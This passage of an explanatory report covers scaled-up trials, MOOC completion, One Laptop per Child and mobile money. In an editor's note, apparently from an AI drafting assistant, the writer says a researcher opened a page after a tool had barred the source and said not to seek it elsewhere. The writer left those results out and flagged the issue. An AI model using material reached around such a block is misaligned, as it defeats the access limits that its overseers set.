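Shrinking effects would not necessarily make forecasts overshoot if researchers and officials allowed for all these problems. The evidence on their predictions is mixed. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts how much effort online workers would put into a button-pressing task under 15 different incentives. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank were no more accurate than the others.

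Researchers can also predict, with some accuracy, which published findings will replicate. According to *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022), experts' predictions in four earlier projects were correct 66 per cent of the time in surveys and 73 per cent of the time in prediction markets, where participants bet on the outcome.

The broadest evidence comes from DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), whose *Forecasting Social Science* analysed 53,298 forecasts for the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite predictions of their findings. For the 66 projects with results, forecasters did overestimate effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, expertise in the field made no difference,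 and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) found that 640 professional behavioural scientists across five studies predicted no better than simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect", and often did worse. Forecasts can be this inaccurate and still be informative. Suppose three programmes have true effects of 0, 1 and 2 points, and forecasters expect 3, 5 and 7. They have ranked the programmes perfectly, but guessing zero every time would have been closer on all three. The remedy is to shrink the forecasts towards a realistic average, as in reference class forecasting. DellaVigna and Vivalt show how researchers can use such corrected forecasts to design trials with more statistical power.

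Few of these studies collected forecasts of results at scale. DellaVigna and Linos did, and the forecasts varied with experience. The median academic expected the nudge-unit trials to have an average effect of 4 points, almost three times the actual figure. The median nudge practitioner expected 1.95, which was much closer. But the academics underestimated the published trials, expecting 7 points when those trials had reported 8.7.

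Officials who decide on programmes may be harder to correct. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers initially expected more from development programmes than practitioners and researchers did, and were more certain of their views, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. Participants who saw evaluation results changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad, and paid little attention to how precise the results were. People who react this way will give too much weight to a small trial that finds a large effect.

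### Programmes that keep their effect

Trial results do not always shrink in large programmes, and some of the benefit can remain when they do. Opower's later sites still achieved about three-quarters of the early savings. Some programmes have also recovered after a failed expansion. Pratham, an Indian education charity, groups children for lessons by what they can already do instead of by age. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues report in *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (2017) that the method worked well with Pratham's volunteers but often failed when government teachers were trained in it and then carried on teaching as before. In the state of Haryana, the team set aside a daily hour for the method and had school supervisors support the teachers. Hindi scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations. In Uttar Pradesh, intensive camps led by Pratham's own staff raised scores by more than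 0.6 standard deviations.

In *Experimentation at Scale* (2017), Muralidharan and Niehaus urged researchers to draw participants from the whole population a policy would serve, test programmes at the size a government would run them, and randomise whole areas large enough to capture effects on neighbours and markets. The Indian payment-card trial followed this approach. Such trials cost more and need a government willing to wait for the results, so small trials remain useful for finding out whether an idea can work at all.

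The economist John List, who wrote *The Voltage Effect* (2022) about why ideas fail at scale, recommends building the constraints a full programme is likely to face into the first trial. Researchers would test the best version of the programme alongside one with ordinary staff, a realistic budget and typical participants. Before committing to the full programme, a government could compare the two results to see how much of the effect depends on favourable conditions.

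---

*Note for the editor, not part of the section: I left out the design details and results of the Kenyan contract-teacher trial. The researcher opened the only page on it (S7) after a tool had barred the journal version and said not to seek it elsewhere, and I cannot tell whether that bar covers the 2013 working paper. If it does not, the results belong under "Skilled staff and capable organisations". The works named without markers, including those on California, France, Pratham and the Indian payment cards, come from general knowledge or from mentions in the supplied pages and need checking against the originals.*

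## Online courses: from enrolment to completion

Massive open online courses, or MOOCs, were large from the start. In 2011 Sebastian Thrun, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Peter Norvig of Google put their artificial intelligence course online and let anyone join. Thrun announced it in a single email to a professional group, and more than 160,000 people from 190 countries signed up. By May 2012, three new organisations were offering free university courses worldwide.

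### What the founders promised

In an NPR report from January 2012 (KAZU, *Stanford Takes Online Schooling To The Next Academic Level*), Thrun said his own company, Udacity, was "committed to free online education for everybody". Hack Education (2013), a blog about education technology, quotes a Wired interview in which he imagined job applicants touting Udacity degrees within ten years. He thought that within fifty years only ten institutions in the world would be delivering higher education.

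Daphne Koller founded Coursera with her Stanford colleague Andrew Ng. In her TED talk *What we're learning from online education* (2012), Koller described thousands of people queuing for a handful of places at the University of Johannesburg, where a woman died in the stampede when the gates opened. Coursera's goal was to offer the best courses from the best universities to everyone in the world for free. Koller argued that this would establish education as "a fundamental human right" and let anyone with "the ability and the motivation" gain the skills for a better life.

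The third organisation was edX, a non-profit to which Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each committed 30 million dollars. At its launch, its president, Anant Agarwal, said it would "completely change the world", according to MIT Open Learning's *MIT and Harvard launch a ‘revolution in education’*. EducationWorld reported that he also thought its courses could reach a billion people.

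Only Thrun's statements to Wired were predictions with dates. Agarwal's billion was an estimate of potential, and Koller's hopes depended on learners' ability and motivation. All three founders talked mainly about access, and none of these statements included a figure for how many learners would finish a course or how much they would gain. MIT's president, Susan Hockfield, was more cautious and called edX "genuinely an experiment".

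Past cases gave reasons for caution. Harvard Magazine's *EdX, joint online learning venture by Harvard and MIT, announced* (2012) recalled AllLearn, an online venture by Oxford, Yale and Stanford that closed for financial reasons in 2006, and Fathom, a similar project involving Columbia and the London School of Economics that also shut down. Those ventures charged fees, so their failures may not have applied to free courses, but people had made similar promises about free broadcasts. *Democratizing Education?* (Hansen and Reich, 2015) quotes a claim from the 1930s that radio would make the underprivileged school privileged, and a similar one about television from the 1960s.

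### From registration to a passing grade

In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) used records shared by Harvard and MIT to analyse every course the two universities ran on edX from the platform's start in 2012 to May 2018. The data cover 565 runs of 261 courses, with 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million learners. Other universities and platforms may have had different results.

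In the average course, 52 per cent of the people who registered never opened it. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente call those who did open it "participants" and use them as the base for completion rates. In 2017–18, 30,650 of the 980,589 participants, or 3.13 per cent, earned a passing grade. Measured against all registrations, the rate was below 1.8 per cent.

Few learners came back for another course. Of the people who first registered in 2012–13, 38 per cent registered again the following year. Of those who first registered in 2016–17, 10 per cent did so according to the supplementary tables, although the article's text gives 7 per cent. Some may have learned what they wanted or moved to another platform. But Coursera's business plan, which Koller called a "blue ocean strategy", was to turn people outside higher education into regular online learners and earn money from those who bought certificates.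 Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente concluded that demand had never grown as such a plan required.

Learners still earned about 293,000 passing grades in courses from just two universities over the five years to May 2018. A forecast of several hundred thousand completed courses would have been about right.

### Differences between countries and neighbourhoods

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente also counted enrolments and certificates by country, using the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Dividing certificates by enrolments gives the following rates:

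| Human development in learner's country | Certificates per 100 enrolments, 2012–13 | 2014–15 | 2017–18 | Share of all enrolments, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 55.6% |
| High | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 17.8% |
| Medium | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.72 | 23.4% |
| Low | 6.3 | 2.6 | 0.54 | 3.2% |

By 2017–18, an enrolment from a country with very high human development was almost three times as likely to end in a certificate as one from a country with low human development. Up to 2014–15, the number of certificates roughly matches the number of passing grades, but from 2016–17 it matches only the number of passing grades among people who had paid for a certificate. The later figures therefore combine finishing a course with being able and willing to pay for a certificate, so they do not show that learners in richer countries were three times as likely to finish.

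The earlier figures are a better guide to completion, and they show a smaller gap. In 2014–15 the completion rate was 3.5 per cent in the most developed countries and 2.6 per cent in the least developed, and in 2012–13 the least developed countries had the higher rate. The difference in enrolment was larger. Countries with low human development accounted for only 2 to 4 per cent of enrolments in any year.

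Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's table shows that countries with very high human development accounted for 62 per cent of the rise in enrolments between 2012–13 and the peak in 2015–16, and countries with medium human development for another 19 per cent. These figures support a weaker claim than the one they made, that nearly all the growth in registrations and certificates came from the world's most affluent countries. *The road to real results for online learning in developing countries* (Cheney, 2017) reports that 45 per cent of Coursera's 24 million users in 2017 were from developing countries.

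National averages also hide differences within countries. Hansen and Reich studied 164,198 people in the United States who took part in 68 Harvard and MIT courses between 2012 and 2014. They matched each person's address to a census area of about 1,500 people. On average, participants lived in areas with a median household income of $69,641, about $12,000 above the national figure. For participants aged 13 to 17, the difference was about $23,000.

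Among adults, most of this inequality arose before the course began. Hansen and Reich compared neighbourhoods one standard deviation apart in income (about 30,500 dollars). Across all ages, people in the richer neighbourhood had 44 per cent higher odds of taking part, but participants from there had only 6 per cent higher odds of earning a certificate. Among teenagers, family background mattered both for taking part and for earning a certificate. Teenagers with a parent who had a bachelor's degree had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate as others of the same age in the same course.

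These findings are correlations drawn from limited data. Only 57 per cent of American participants in the age range gave an address that the researchers could match, and a neighbourhood's income is only a rough guide to a family's. Unequal use also does not prove that a technology widens gaps in what people learn. Hansen and Reich cite the children's television programme *Sesame Street*. Early research found that advantaged children watched it more and learned at least as much from it, but a later study found that it narrowed the gap in readiness for school.

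### Whether completion is the right measure

Many researchers object to judging MOOCs by completion. Joyner (2022), in *Meet Me in the Middle*, explains that universities raised their graduation rates partly by choosing students who were likely to graduate, whereas anyone can join a MOOC. Removing fees and entry requirements brings in less committed people, so a low completion rate may be a side effect of wide access. Judging a course by completion also wrongly treats someone who signs up out of curiosity and leaves after two lectures as a failure.

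If browsing explains the low rates, people who intend to finish should mostly do so. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's data include learners who said in a survey before the course that they meant to complete it, and learners who paid to try for a certificate. The last column of the table comes from subtracting the payers from the totals:

| Year | All participants | Said they meant to finish | Paid | Did not pay |
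|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44.2% | 4.7% |
| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50.2% | 4.9% |
| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 49.7% | 2.9% |
| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56.4% | 1.6% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46.0% | 1.0% |

The objection is partly right. In 2017–18, people who meant to finish were five times as likely to do so as participants in general, but about 85 per cent of them still did not finish. The share may be even higher among everyone who meant to finish, because this group includes only 4 per cent of participants, and people who answer a survey before a course are probably keener than those who skip it. On the other hand, ticking a box to say you intend to finish takes little commitment, and some of these learners may have found that the course did not suit them.

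Paying is a stronger sign of commitment, but over the five years only about half of those who paid finished. The payers' higher completion rate does not show that charging people makes them persist, because committed learners are more likely to pay, and some may wait to see how the course is going before paying.

The table also helps explain why overall completion fell after 2014–15. By 2017–18, the rate had fallen by only about four percentage points among payers and about two among those who meant to finish. Among people who did not pay, it fell from 4.9 to 1.0 per cent. That drop came as learners began having to buy certificates, which suggests that many had been working towards a free one. Some people who would once have finished for free may also have started paying.

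A further objection is that completion measures sustained use rather than the net effect on each learner. Connor Diemand-Yauman, who left Coursera to run a non-profit for organisations in poorer countries, joked that a provider that aimed only for completion would end up making cat videos. He told Cheney that completion rates are a very poor guide to real outcomes.

There is far less evidence on net effects. *Teaching well-being at scale* compared people taking a free online course, *The Science of Well-Being*, with people taking an introductory psychology course. Well-being rose more among those on the well-being course. This is a fairer test than a before-and-after survey, though people who choose a course on happiness may differ from those who choose general psychology. In 2012, Koller said she knew of many students who had used their certificates to get better jobs, but this evidence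 is weaker because she offered no comparison group.

### Attempts to raise completion

René Kizilcec and his colleagues found that among about 1.8 million people who enrolled in Stanford's MOOCs between 2012 and 2015, those in less developed countries were less likely to finish. They suspected that some of these learners left because they felt they did not belong. Psychologists call this social identity threat, the fear that others will see you as less capable because of your group. It can impair memory and performance.

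The researchers then ran two randomised trials, one in a Stanford computer science course with 2,286 learners and the other in a Harvard public policy course with 1,165. Before starting, some learners wrote about how the course reflected their most important values. Others read and summarised accounts by earlier students who had worried about fitting in and later felt more comfortable. A control group did an exercise on study skills, according to MIT News' *Small interventions, big effects*.

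Stanford News' *Brief interventions help online learners persist with coursework, Stanford research finds* (2017) reported that the exercise on values raised completion in less developed countries from 17 to 41 per cent. In one of the courses, however, it slightly lowered completion in developed countries. Only about 370 learners in the first trial, 16 per cent of the total, were in less developed countries, and the team divided them among three exercises, so each group was small.

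Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020) then ran a much larger test, reported in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*. Over two and a half years, they tried a set of established exercises in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford, with about a quarter of a million students from nearly every country. They expected medium to large effects, as in the earlier trials, but found that the average effect could shrink by a factor of ten. The effect of Opower's letters fell much less at later sites.

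One set of exercises helped students plan and manage their own work. *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education* reports that in earlier, smaller trials, prompts to make a plan raised completion by 29 per cent among committed students. In the large test, such exercises increased activity in the first few weeks but did not affect the share of students who finished.

The exercise on values did better, but only in courses where completion was lower in developing countries than in richer ones. In those courses, it raised completion in developing countries enough to close the gap. Kizilcec and colleagues registered new hypotheses before each wave of data collection, so this result is more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. It is hard to use, though, because machine learning did little to help the team predict which courses would have a gap or match individual students with the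 exercise that would help them.

More intensive support may work better. St George's University in Grenada had an 11 per cent completion rate for its first MOOC, on human and veterinary medicine. Cheney reports that the rate rose to 23 per cent the next year, after the university redesigned the course and added live office hours, video meetings and student-created seminars. The university also changed the platform and the content, and different people enrolled, so the comparison does not show how much of the rise came from live contact. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente cite research finding that learners' most important support came from advisers, tutors and groups of fellow students. This support complements the course but, unlike a recorded lecture, costs more with each additional student.

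### From free courses to paid degrees

The platforms turned towards learners who could pay. Udacity tried working with San José State University, which Lashinsky (2014), in *In conversation with*, described as a failed experiment. By April 2014 Udacity had moved to a "freemium" model based on job skills. In May 2018 edX decided to start charging for material that had been free, and that October it became the last of the major providers to announce full online master's degrees. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente cite a $21,000 accounting degree from Indiana and a $22,000 business degree from Illinois as examples.

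Harvard and MIT sold edX for $800 million in 2021 to 2U, a company that runs online degrees for universities. 2U filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024. The consulting firm Accenture bought Udacity that same year. In December 2025, Coursera agreed to merge with Udemy, a marketplace for courses by independent teachers.

The best-documented success is the online master's degree in computer science that the Georgia Institute of Technology launched with Udacity in 2014. Joyner, who works at the university, puts the total cost at between 6,900 and 8,400 dollars. The university admits everyone who meets its basic requirements, which has meant 74 per cent of applicants, compared with 10 per cent for the campus version. By summer 2021, 23,835 students had enrolled.

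Georgia Tech's students persisted far more often than MOOC learners. They completed between 71 and 76 per cent of their enrolments in individual courses, depending on which grade counts as completion. Joyner also found that 68 per cent of all students had graduated or were still enrolled, but that figure includes recent arrivals who had hardly had time to leave. Among those who started between 2014 and spring 2019, between 37 and 45 per cent had dropped out, depending on the intake. Georgia Tech's students pay, must apply for admission, face firm deadlines and work towards a recognised degree, and it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

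A degree like this adds little if its students would otherwise have studied elsewhere. Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais tested this in *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (2019), using a grade cut-off for admission that applicants did not know about. Applicants just above the cut-off should resemble those just below it, except that they had the chance to enrol. That chance greatly increased the share who enrolled in any formal education, so the programme was mostly not taking students from other universities. The researchers estimated that it would raise the number of Americans earning a master's degree in computer science each year by about 7 per cent.

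That is good evidence of a net effect on enrolment, though not on earnings. The demand came mainly from Americans in mid-career, and Joyner describes the typical student as a working professional in their mid-thirties. Applicants need a four-year bachelor's degree and some previous study of computer science, so people seeking a first university place, such as those who queued in Johannesburg, are not eligible.

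## One Laptop per Child: computers without changes in teaching

Online courses mostly reached people who already had a computer and a good education. One Laptop per Child (OLPC) aimed to reach children who had no computer and often attended a weak school. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, presented the idea at the World Economic Forum in January 2005. The idea was that children would use a 100-dollar computer to teach themselves and each other (Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma, 2009, *One laptop per child*).

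### The theory of learning

The theory came from Seymour Papert, a long-time colleague of Negroponte's at MIT. Papert's "constructionism" holds that children learn best by making things, such as a computer program, and he thought each child needed their own computer to do it. He compared sharing a laptop to sharing a pencil. In a 2005 lecture published by the Carnegie Council, Negroponte said that children learn to walk and talk by exploring, but at six they enter schools where they learn by being told. He argued that a laptop would let them keep exploring.

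Teachers had only a small part in this. Negroponte said in the lecture that he wanted them on his side, but they were not "the major agents of change". He planned to train them by having someone from MIT spend three weeks with about 30 teachers in Brazil. Some 25 of them would each train another 30, and four rounds would produce more than 100,000 trained teachers. By 2007, according to Kraemer and colleagues, he was saying the project was "not about training teachers" or about curriculum.

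*Can One Laptop per Child Save the World's Poor?* (Warschauer and Ames, 2010) quotes Negroponte's reasons for not relying on teachers. He said that some rural teachers had only a sixth-grade education and that in some countries as many as a third never turned up. Papert added that tens of millions of people had learned to use a computer without a teacher. That was true, but it did not show that students could learn mathematics on a computer without a teacher.

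Negroponte's chief evidence came from Maine, which had been giving laptops to schoolchildren since 2002. He said truancy had dropped to almost zero and pupils were more motivated. But Warschauer and Ames point out that most such American programmes also paid for technical support, teacher training and new curricula, so their results are weak evidence about laptops alone. Negroponte saw no need for pilot projects or controlled trials of his own, comparing laptops to electricity, whose benefits nobody would think of testing.

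### Price and sales

Many of Negroponte's forecasts had dates and numbers, so they are easy to check. Negroponte (2005) wrote in The Economist that the laptop would arrive in late 2006 and that the eventual goal was to reach more than a billion schoolchildren. In his lecture, he spoke of making as many as 200 million machines in the second year. At the time, the whole industry was making just under 50 million laptops a year. Education Week (2006) reported a lower target of up to 150 million by 2008.

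Manufacturing began only in late 2007. Warschauer and Ames report that by August 2010 OLPC had delivered or taken orders for about 1.5 million laptops, 1 per cent of the 150 million. Ames reports in *The Media Machine* that the total later passed 2.5 million.

The price did not fall as planned either. It was 175 dollars in April 2007, when Negroponte expected costs to drop by about 25 per cent a year, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2007). At that rate the laptop would have cost just under 100 dollars two years later. Instead, OLPC listed it at 199 dollars in 2009, excluding installation, training and repairs.

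Those extra costs undermined the case that poor countries could afford the scheme. Negroponte had argued that even the poorest country spent about 200 dollars a year on each child's education, so it could pay 20 dollars a year for a laptop that lasted five years. Warschauer and Ames cite an estimate of 75 dollars per pupil per year for a full programme. Rwanda, which joined the scheme, was spending about 109 dollars a year on each primary pupil.

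OLPC at first accepted only orders for a million laptops or more, then lowered the minimum to 250,000 and eventually dropped it. Brazil, Libya and Nigeria each committed early on to buy a million, but none did. Libya chose a rival machine from Intel, partly because OLPC would not itself provide repairs, upgrades or teacher training. More than 80 per cent of the laptops went to countries that the World Bank classed as high or upper-middle income, so the project fell short of its forecast in breadth as well as in size and speed.

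The project did have one large effect beyond its own sales. It showed computer makers that a laptop for under 200 dollars was possible, and they began selling cheap models of their own. Kraemer and colleagues thought OLPC's apparent failure might be a step towards a broader success, but doubted that commercial firms could profitably reach the poorest children.

### The trial in Peru

Peru acquired about 902,000 of the laptops, more than any other country. In 2009 a lottery determined which of a group of poor rural schools would receive them, so researchers had the controlled trial that Negroponte had thought unnecessary.

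*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) reported results from 319 schools after about 15 months. Treated schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in control schools. In the previous week, 82 per cent of pupils in treated schools had used a computer at school, compared with 26 per cent in control schools, and 42 per cent had used one at home, compared with 4 per cent.

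Average scores in mathematics and language were 0.003 standard deviations higher in schools that received laptops, with a margin of error that allowed for a gain of up to about 0.11. For comparison, a gain of 0.05 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 52nd percentile. Pupils did not attend more often, spend longer on homework or become more motivated. They did not read more either, although the laptops held about 200 e-books and only 26 per cent of pupils in control schools had more than five books at home. The one encouraging result was a rise of 0.11 standard deviations across three tests of reasoning, vocabulary and mental speed. This equals about five months of normal progress, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

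Teachers might need more than 15 months to learn how to use the laptops well. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore followed a different set of 531 rural schools for ten years. A lottery had assigned 296 schools to receive laptops and 235 to the control group. By the end of 2009, the treated schools had gone from no OLPC laptops to almost one per pupil.

The main test of the schools was the national exam that pupils take in second grade. A second-grader has had at most two years with a laptop, so the results from 2009 to 2016 mainly show whether schools got better at using the machines. They show no such improvement. Across all years, the team ruled out gains of more than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading, with 95 per cent confidence. The exams can probably detect a modest benefit from technology, because a non-randomised study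 by Lakdawala and colleagues used them and found gains of 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations five years after Peruvian schools got internet access.

In schools that received laptops, the share of pupils who moved up to the next grade each year was 1 percentage point lower than the 86.9 per cent in control schools. The evidence for this drop is not strong. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025) reports that the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level on its own, but barely at the 10 per cent level after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

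The researchers also followed individual pupils through secondary school and into university. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier working paper version of the study, reported that treated pupils were less likely to finish primary and secondary school on time. The 2025 version supersedes it and finds no significant effect on finishing either level, on secondary school exam results or on university enrolment. In their summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) still estimate a drop of 2.1 percentage points in the share of pupils finishing primary school on time, but say the true effect could be zero.

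### Why the laptops did not raise scores

In 2013 the team surveyed teachers and pupils in 140 of the 531 schools. The results show how far the effects of the laptops reached:

| Measure | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| Teachers who reported training on the laptops | Up 35 percentage points, from 28% in control schools |
| Teachers' digital skills | No significant change |
| Computer use in class, as reported by teachers | Up 0.8 hours a week, from 3.7 in control schools |
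| Pupils who used an OLPC laptop at home the day before | Up 20 percentage points |
| Pupils' skill with the OLPC laptop | Up 0.4 standard deviations |
| Pupils' internet skills | No significant change |
| Pupils' reasoning and other cognitive skills | No significant change |

The programme was supposed to give teachers a 40-hour course, but more than a third of those in treated schools did not report any training. Those who attended seem to have learned little that lasted. Pupils became much better at using the laptop, as Papert had predicted, but did no better on the kinds of cognitive test that had shown promising results after 15 months.

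The difference in classroom use may have been small because control schools also had laptops. The government began giving these schools some in 2011, and by 2019 they had 0.4 per pupil. The survey therefore compared schools that had a laptop for nearly every child with schools where children often had to share. A few shared laptops may have been enough for the lessons teachers wanted to give. But laptops in control schools do not explain the flat exam results, because Cueto and colleagues found the same pattern in the early years, when those schools had almost none.

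How the laptops were used probably mattered more than how many hours they were used. Cristia and colleagues examined the laptops' records and found that much of the activity was word processing, games, music and recording sound and video. None of the software followed the mathematics or language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions on which program to use for which lesson. Warschauer and Ames cite an early evaluation in which only 7 per cent of Peruvian teachers received help with using the laptops in their teaching. Some schools also had only one power socket, in the principal's office.

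The Peruvian trial does not prove that better support would have raised scores, because it did not randomly vary the amount of support. Other OLPC programmes differed more in what they provided, but comparisons between them are much less rigorous.

### Programmes with more and less support

Birmingham, Alabama, came closest to Negroponte's original plan. The city gave laptops to children in the first five grades but offered teachers only two hours of paid training and did not fund classroom internet access. According to Warschauer and Ames, about 80 per cent of pupils said they seldom or never used the laptops at school. Nineteen months after the laptops arrived at one school, only 40 per cent of its pupils had a working one with them.

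The charity Paraguay Educa put 15 full-time trainers into ten schools and sent technicians to each school every week. Classroom use rose significantly, but use outside lessons, which OLPC's leaders expected to matter most, was still low. Ames (2019) found in *The Charisma Machine* that about two-thirds of pupils hardly used their laptops. Fifteen per cent of all pupils hardly used theirs because it was broken, and about half because they were not interested or found it too frustrating. The remaining third used theirs mainly for games, music and videos.

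Repairs also took much more work than OLPC had planned for. Papert had said that an eight-year-old could do 90 per cent of technical support, and OLPC sent only 1 per cent extra laptops as spares. In Jenkins (2019), *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'*, Ames recalls that 15 per cent of the laptops in Paraguay were unusable little more than a year after children received them. When she returned in 2013, the charity's money had begun to run out, and one participant estimated that at most 40 per cent still worked.

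Uruguay had the money and organisation to do this nationally. Its scheme, Plan Ceibal, gave a laptop to every pupil in state primary schools and connected the schools to the internet. Families could post a faulty laptop for free, take it to one of 40 repair centres or wait for a mobile repair team. Warschauer and Ames report that 98 per cent of children with a laptop could get online at school. Even so, 27 per cent of the laptops were out of order in a 2010 survey, and 34 per cent in the poorest schools. Only about a fifth of teachers had pupils use the laptops daily or almost daily.

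Studies of learning in Uruguay disagree. Cristia and colleagues cite a study of 27 schools that found gains in mathematics and language. De Melo, Machado and Miranda, in *El impacto en el aprendizaje del programa Una Laptop por Niño*, used differences in when the laptops reached each region and found no effect on mathematics or reading in the first two years. Yanguas (2020), in *Technology and Educational Choices*, studied longer-term effects by comparing age groups that had more or less exposure to the scheme as children. The scheme closed the gap in computer access between state and private school pupils, but those with more exposure did not stay in education longer, and the gap in schooling remained. None of these studies was a randomised trial, so the evidence is weaker than Peru's, but it suggests that internet access and repairs were not the only missing complements.

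### Adaptive software in India

Mindspark, an Indian computer program, supplies much of what the Peruvian laptops lacked. It tests what each pupil knows and sets work at that level, whatever the pupil's grade. In *Disrupting Education?* (2019), Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian tested it in Delhi with 619 secondary school students, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. A lottery offered about half of them free places at after-school centres, where they spent part of each session on the software and part in a small group with a teaching assistant. After four and a half months, those with places scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi.

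The trial tested the whole package, so the gains could have come from the extra hours or the teaching assistants. At about the same time, James Berry and Priya Mukherjee studied after-school group tutoring in Delhi that did not use the software. They found no effect, which suggests that the software mattered. The participants had also chosen to apply, and the centres' staff had no job other than running the programme.

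In *Adapting for scale*, Muralidharan and Singh (2025) then tested the software in ordinary government schools in Rajasthan. The trial covered 80 schools with about 6,500 pupils, and half of the schools received the programme. Those schools moved between a quarter and half of their mathematics and Hindi lessons into a computer lab. Each lab had a modestly paid local assistant who kept the machines running, and the regular teacher attended to manage the class and answer questions.

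After 18 months, pupils in these schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.20 higher in Hindi. The gains were smaller than in Delhi and took longer, but the team in Peru had ruled out gains even a quarter as large. The Rajasthan pupils did not do better on their school exams, however. Muralidharan and Singh think this is because the exams tested grade-level material, while the software taught pupils at their actual level, which for the average eighth-grader was fourth grade in mathematics.

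Peru's national exams may also have missed some learning, but Cueto and colleagues gave fifth- and sixth-graders their own tests of mathematics and reading and found no gain on those either. The Indian and Peruvian programmes differed in many ways, including the pupils' ages, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the software or the staff.

### Whether technology amplifies existing capacity

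Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in Bangalore, offered a general explanation for results like these in *Geek Heresy* (2015). He argued that technology amplifies the capacity and intentions that people and institutions already have, so computers help a good school but cannot fix a failing one.

If he is right, the same technology should widen the gap between strong and weak schools. Suppose that laptops make any school 10 per cent more effective. Pupils who gain 50 points a year at a strong school would then gain 55, and pupils who gain 10 at a weak school would gain 11, so the difference would grow from 40 points to 44. A poor average result in weak schools, as in Peru, is consistent with his view, but also with laptops being of no use to anyone, so a better test is whether strong schools gain more than weak ones.

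In Paraguay, the children who were already better off tended to use the laptops most creatively, according to Warschauer and Ames. They suggest that such children have relatives and friends who can guide them, and that children who already read well learn more than others when nobody is directing them. Ames also looked for children whom OLPC would have counted as successes and found only a handful. She told Jenkins that a mother, aunt or other carer had encouraged each of them. Many also had another computer at home. This supports Toyama's argument, though it comes from close observation of a few children in one small programme.

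Uruguay's results are harder to explain by amplification, because the country had near-universal literacy and a well-organised education ministry and so should have gained more than rural Peru. It may be that the capacity that mattered was teachers' ability to use laptops in lessons, and that Uruguay lacked it too. But to test the amplification claim fairly, researchers would have to decide which capacity matters and measure it before the laptops arrive.

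The Rajasthan trial contradicts the claim for pupils. Muralidharan and Singh found similar gains for richer and poorer pupils, and for those with high and low starting scores. Weaker pupils made the least progress in the control schools, so the software raised their learning by a larger proportion. It gave them lessons at their own level, which is very hard for a teacher when the mathematics skills in one class range from second to eighth grade. A technology can therefore make up for some missing capacity if its designers build it to do so.

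The schools still needed capable staff to get this benefit. In the third year, cost-cutting left each lab assistant covering three or four schools instead of one. Pupils spent less time on the software and their gains shrank, although each hour on it was still linked to as much learning as before. According to J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India*, use recovered after the programme's managers noticed the drop and worked with the schools to address it. By 2024–25 the software was in more than 2,200 government schools.

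## Mobile money: wide adoption and disputed effects on poverty

The phone company Safaricom launched the mobile money service M-Pesa in Kenya in March 2007. By 2014, M-Pesa had reached about 97 per cent of households. Unlike One Laptop per Child, Safaricom built up the support its technology needed by recruiting shopkeepers across the country to handle customers' cash.

### How a transfer works

Suppose a worker in Nairobi wants to send money to her mother in a distant village. She goes to a mobile money agent, usually a shop, petrol station or chemist, where she registers with an identity document and hands over cash. The agent moves the same amount of electronic money from its account to hers. She chooses the transfer option on her phone and enters her mother's number and the amount. Her mother goes to an agent near the village, transfers the electronic money to that agent and receives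 cash.

The phone company keeps customers' cash in trust accounts at commercial banks. It usually charges for transfers and withdrawals, but often not for deposits. *Mobile Money* (Suri, Aker and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average M-Pesa transfer in 2008 travelled 200 kilometres and cost 35 cents, while taking the money by bus would have cost about 5 dollars.

Agents need electronic money to accept deposits and cash to pay withdrawals. Kenyan agents had to buy about 1,000 dollars of electronic money to start, and they topped up their cash or electronic money almost every day.

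### Why M-Pesa spread in Kenya but not in South Africa

In early 2008 Kenya had fewer than 1,000 bank branches and just over 1,000 cash machines, but M-Pesa already had 3,000 agents. By 2015 the average household lived 1.4 kilometres from a mobile money agent and 6 kilometres from a bank branch. Each new customer also gave existing customers one more person to send money to. Safaricom's large share of the phone market helped it build this network quickly.

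Regulation helped too. Kenya's central bank let Safaricom run M-Pesa without following the rules that apply to banks, and resisted the banks' lobbying for tighter control. Opening a bank account could take weeks, while opening an M-Pesa account took minutes.

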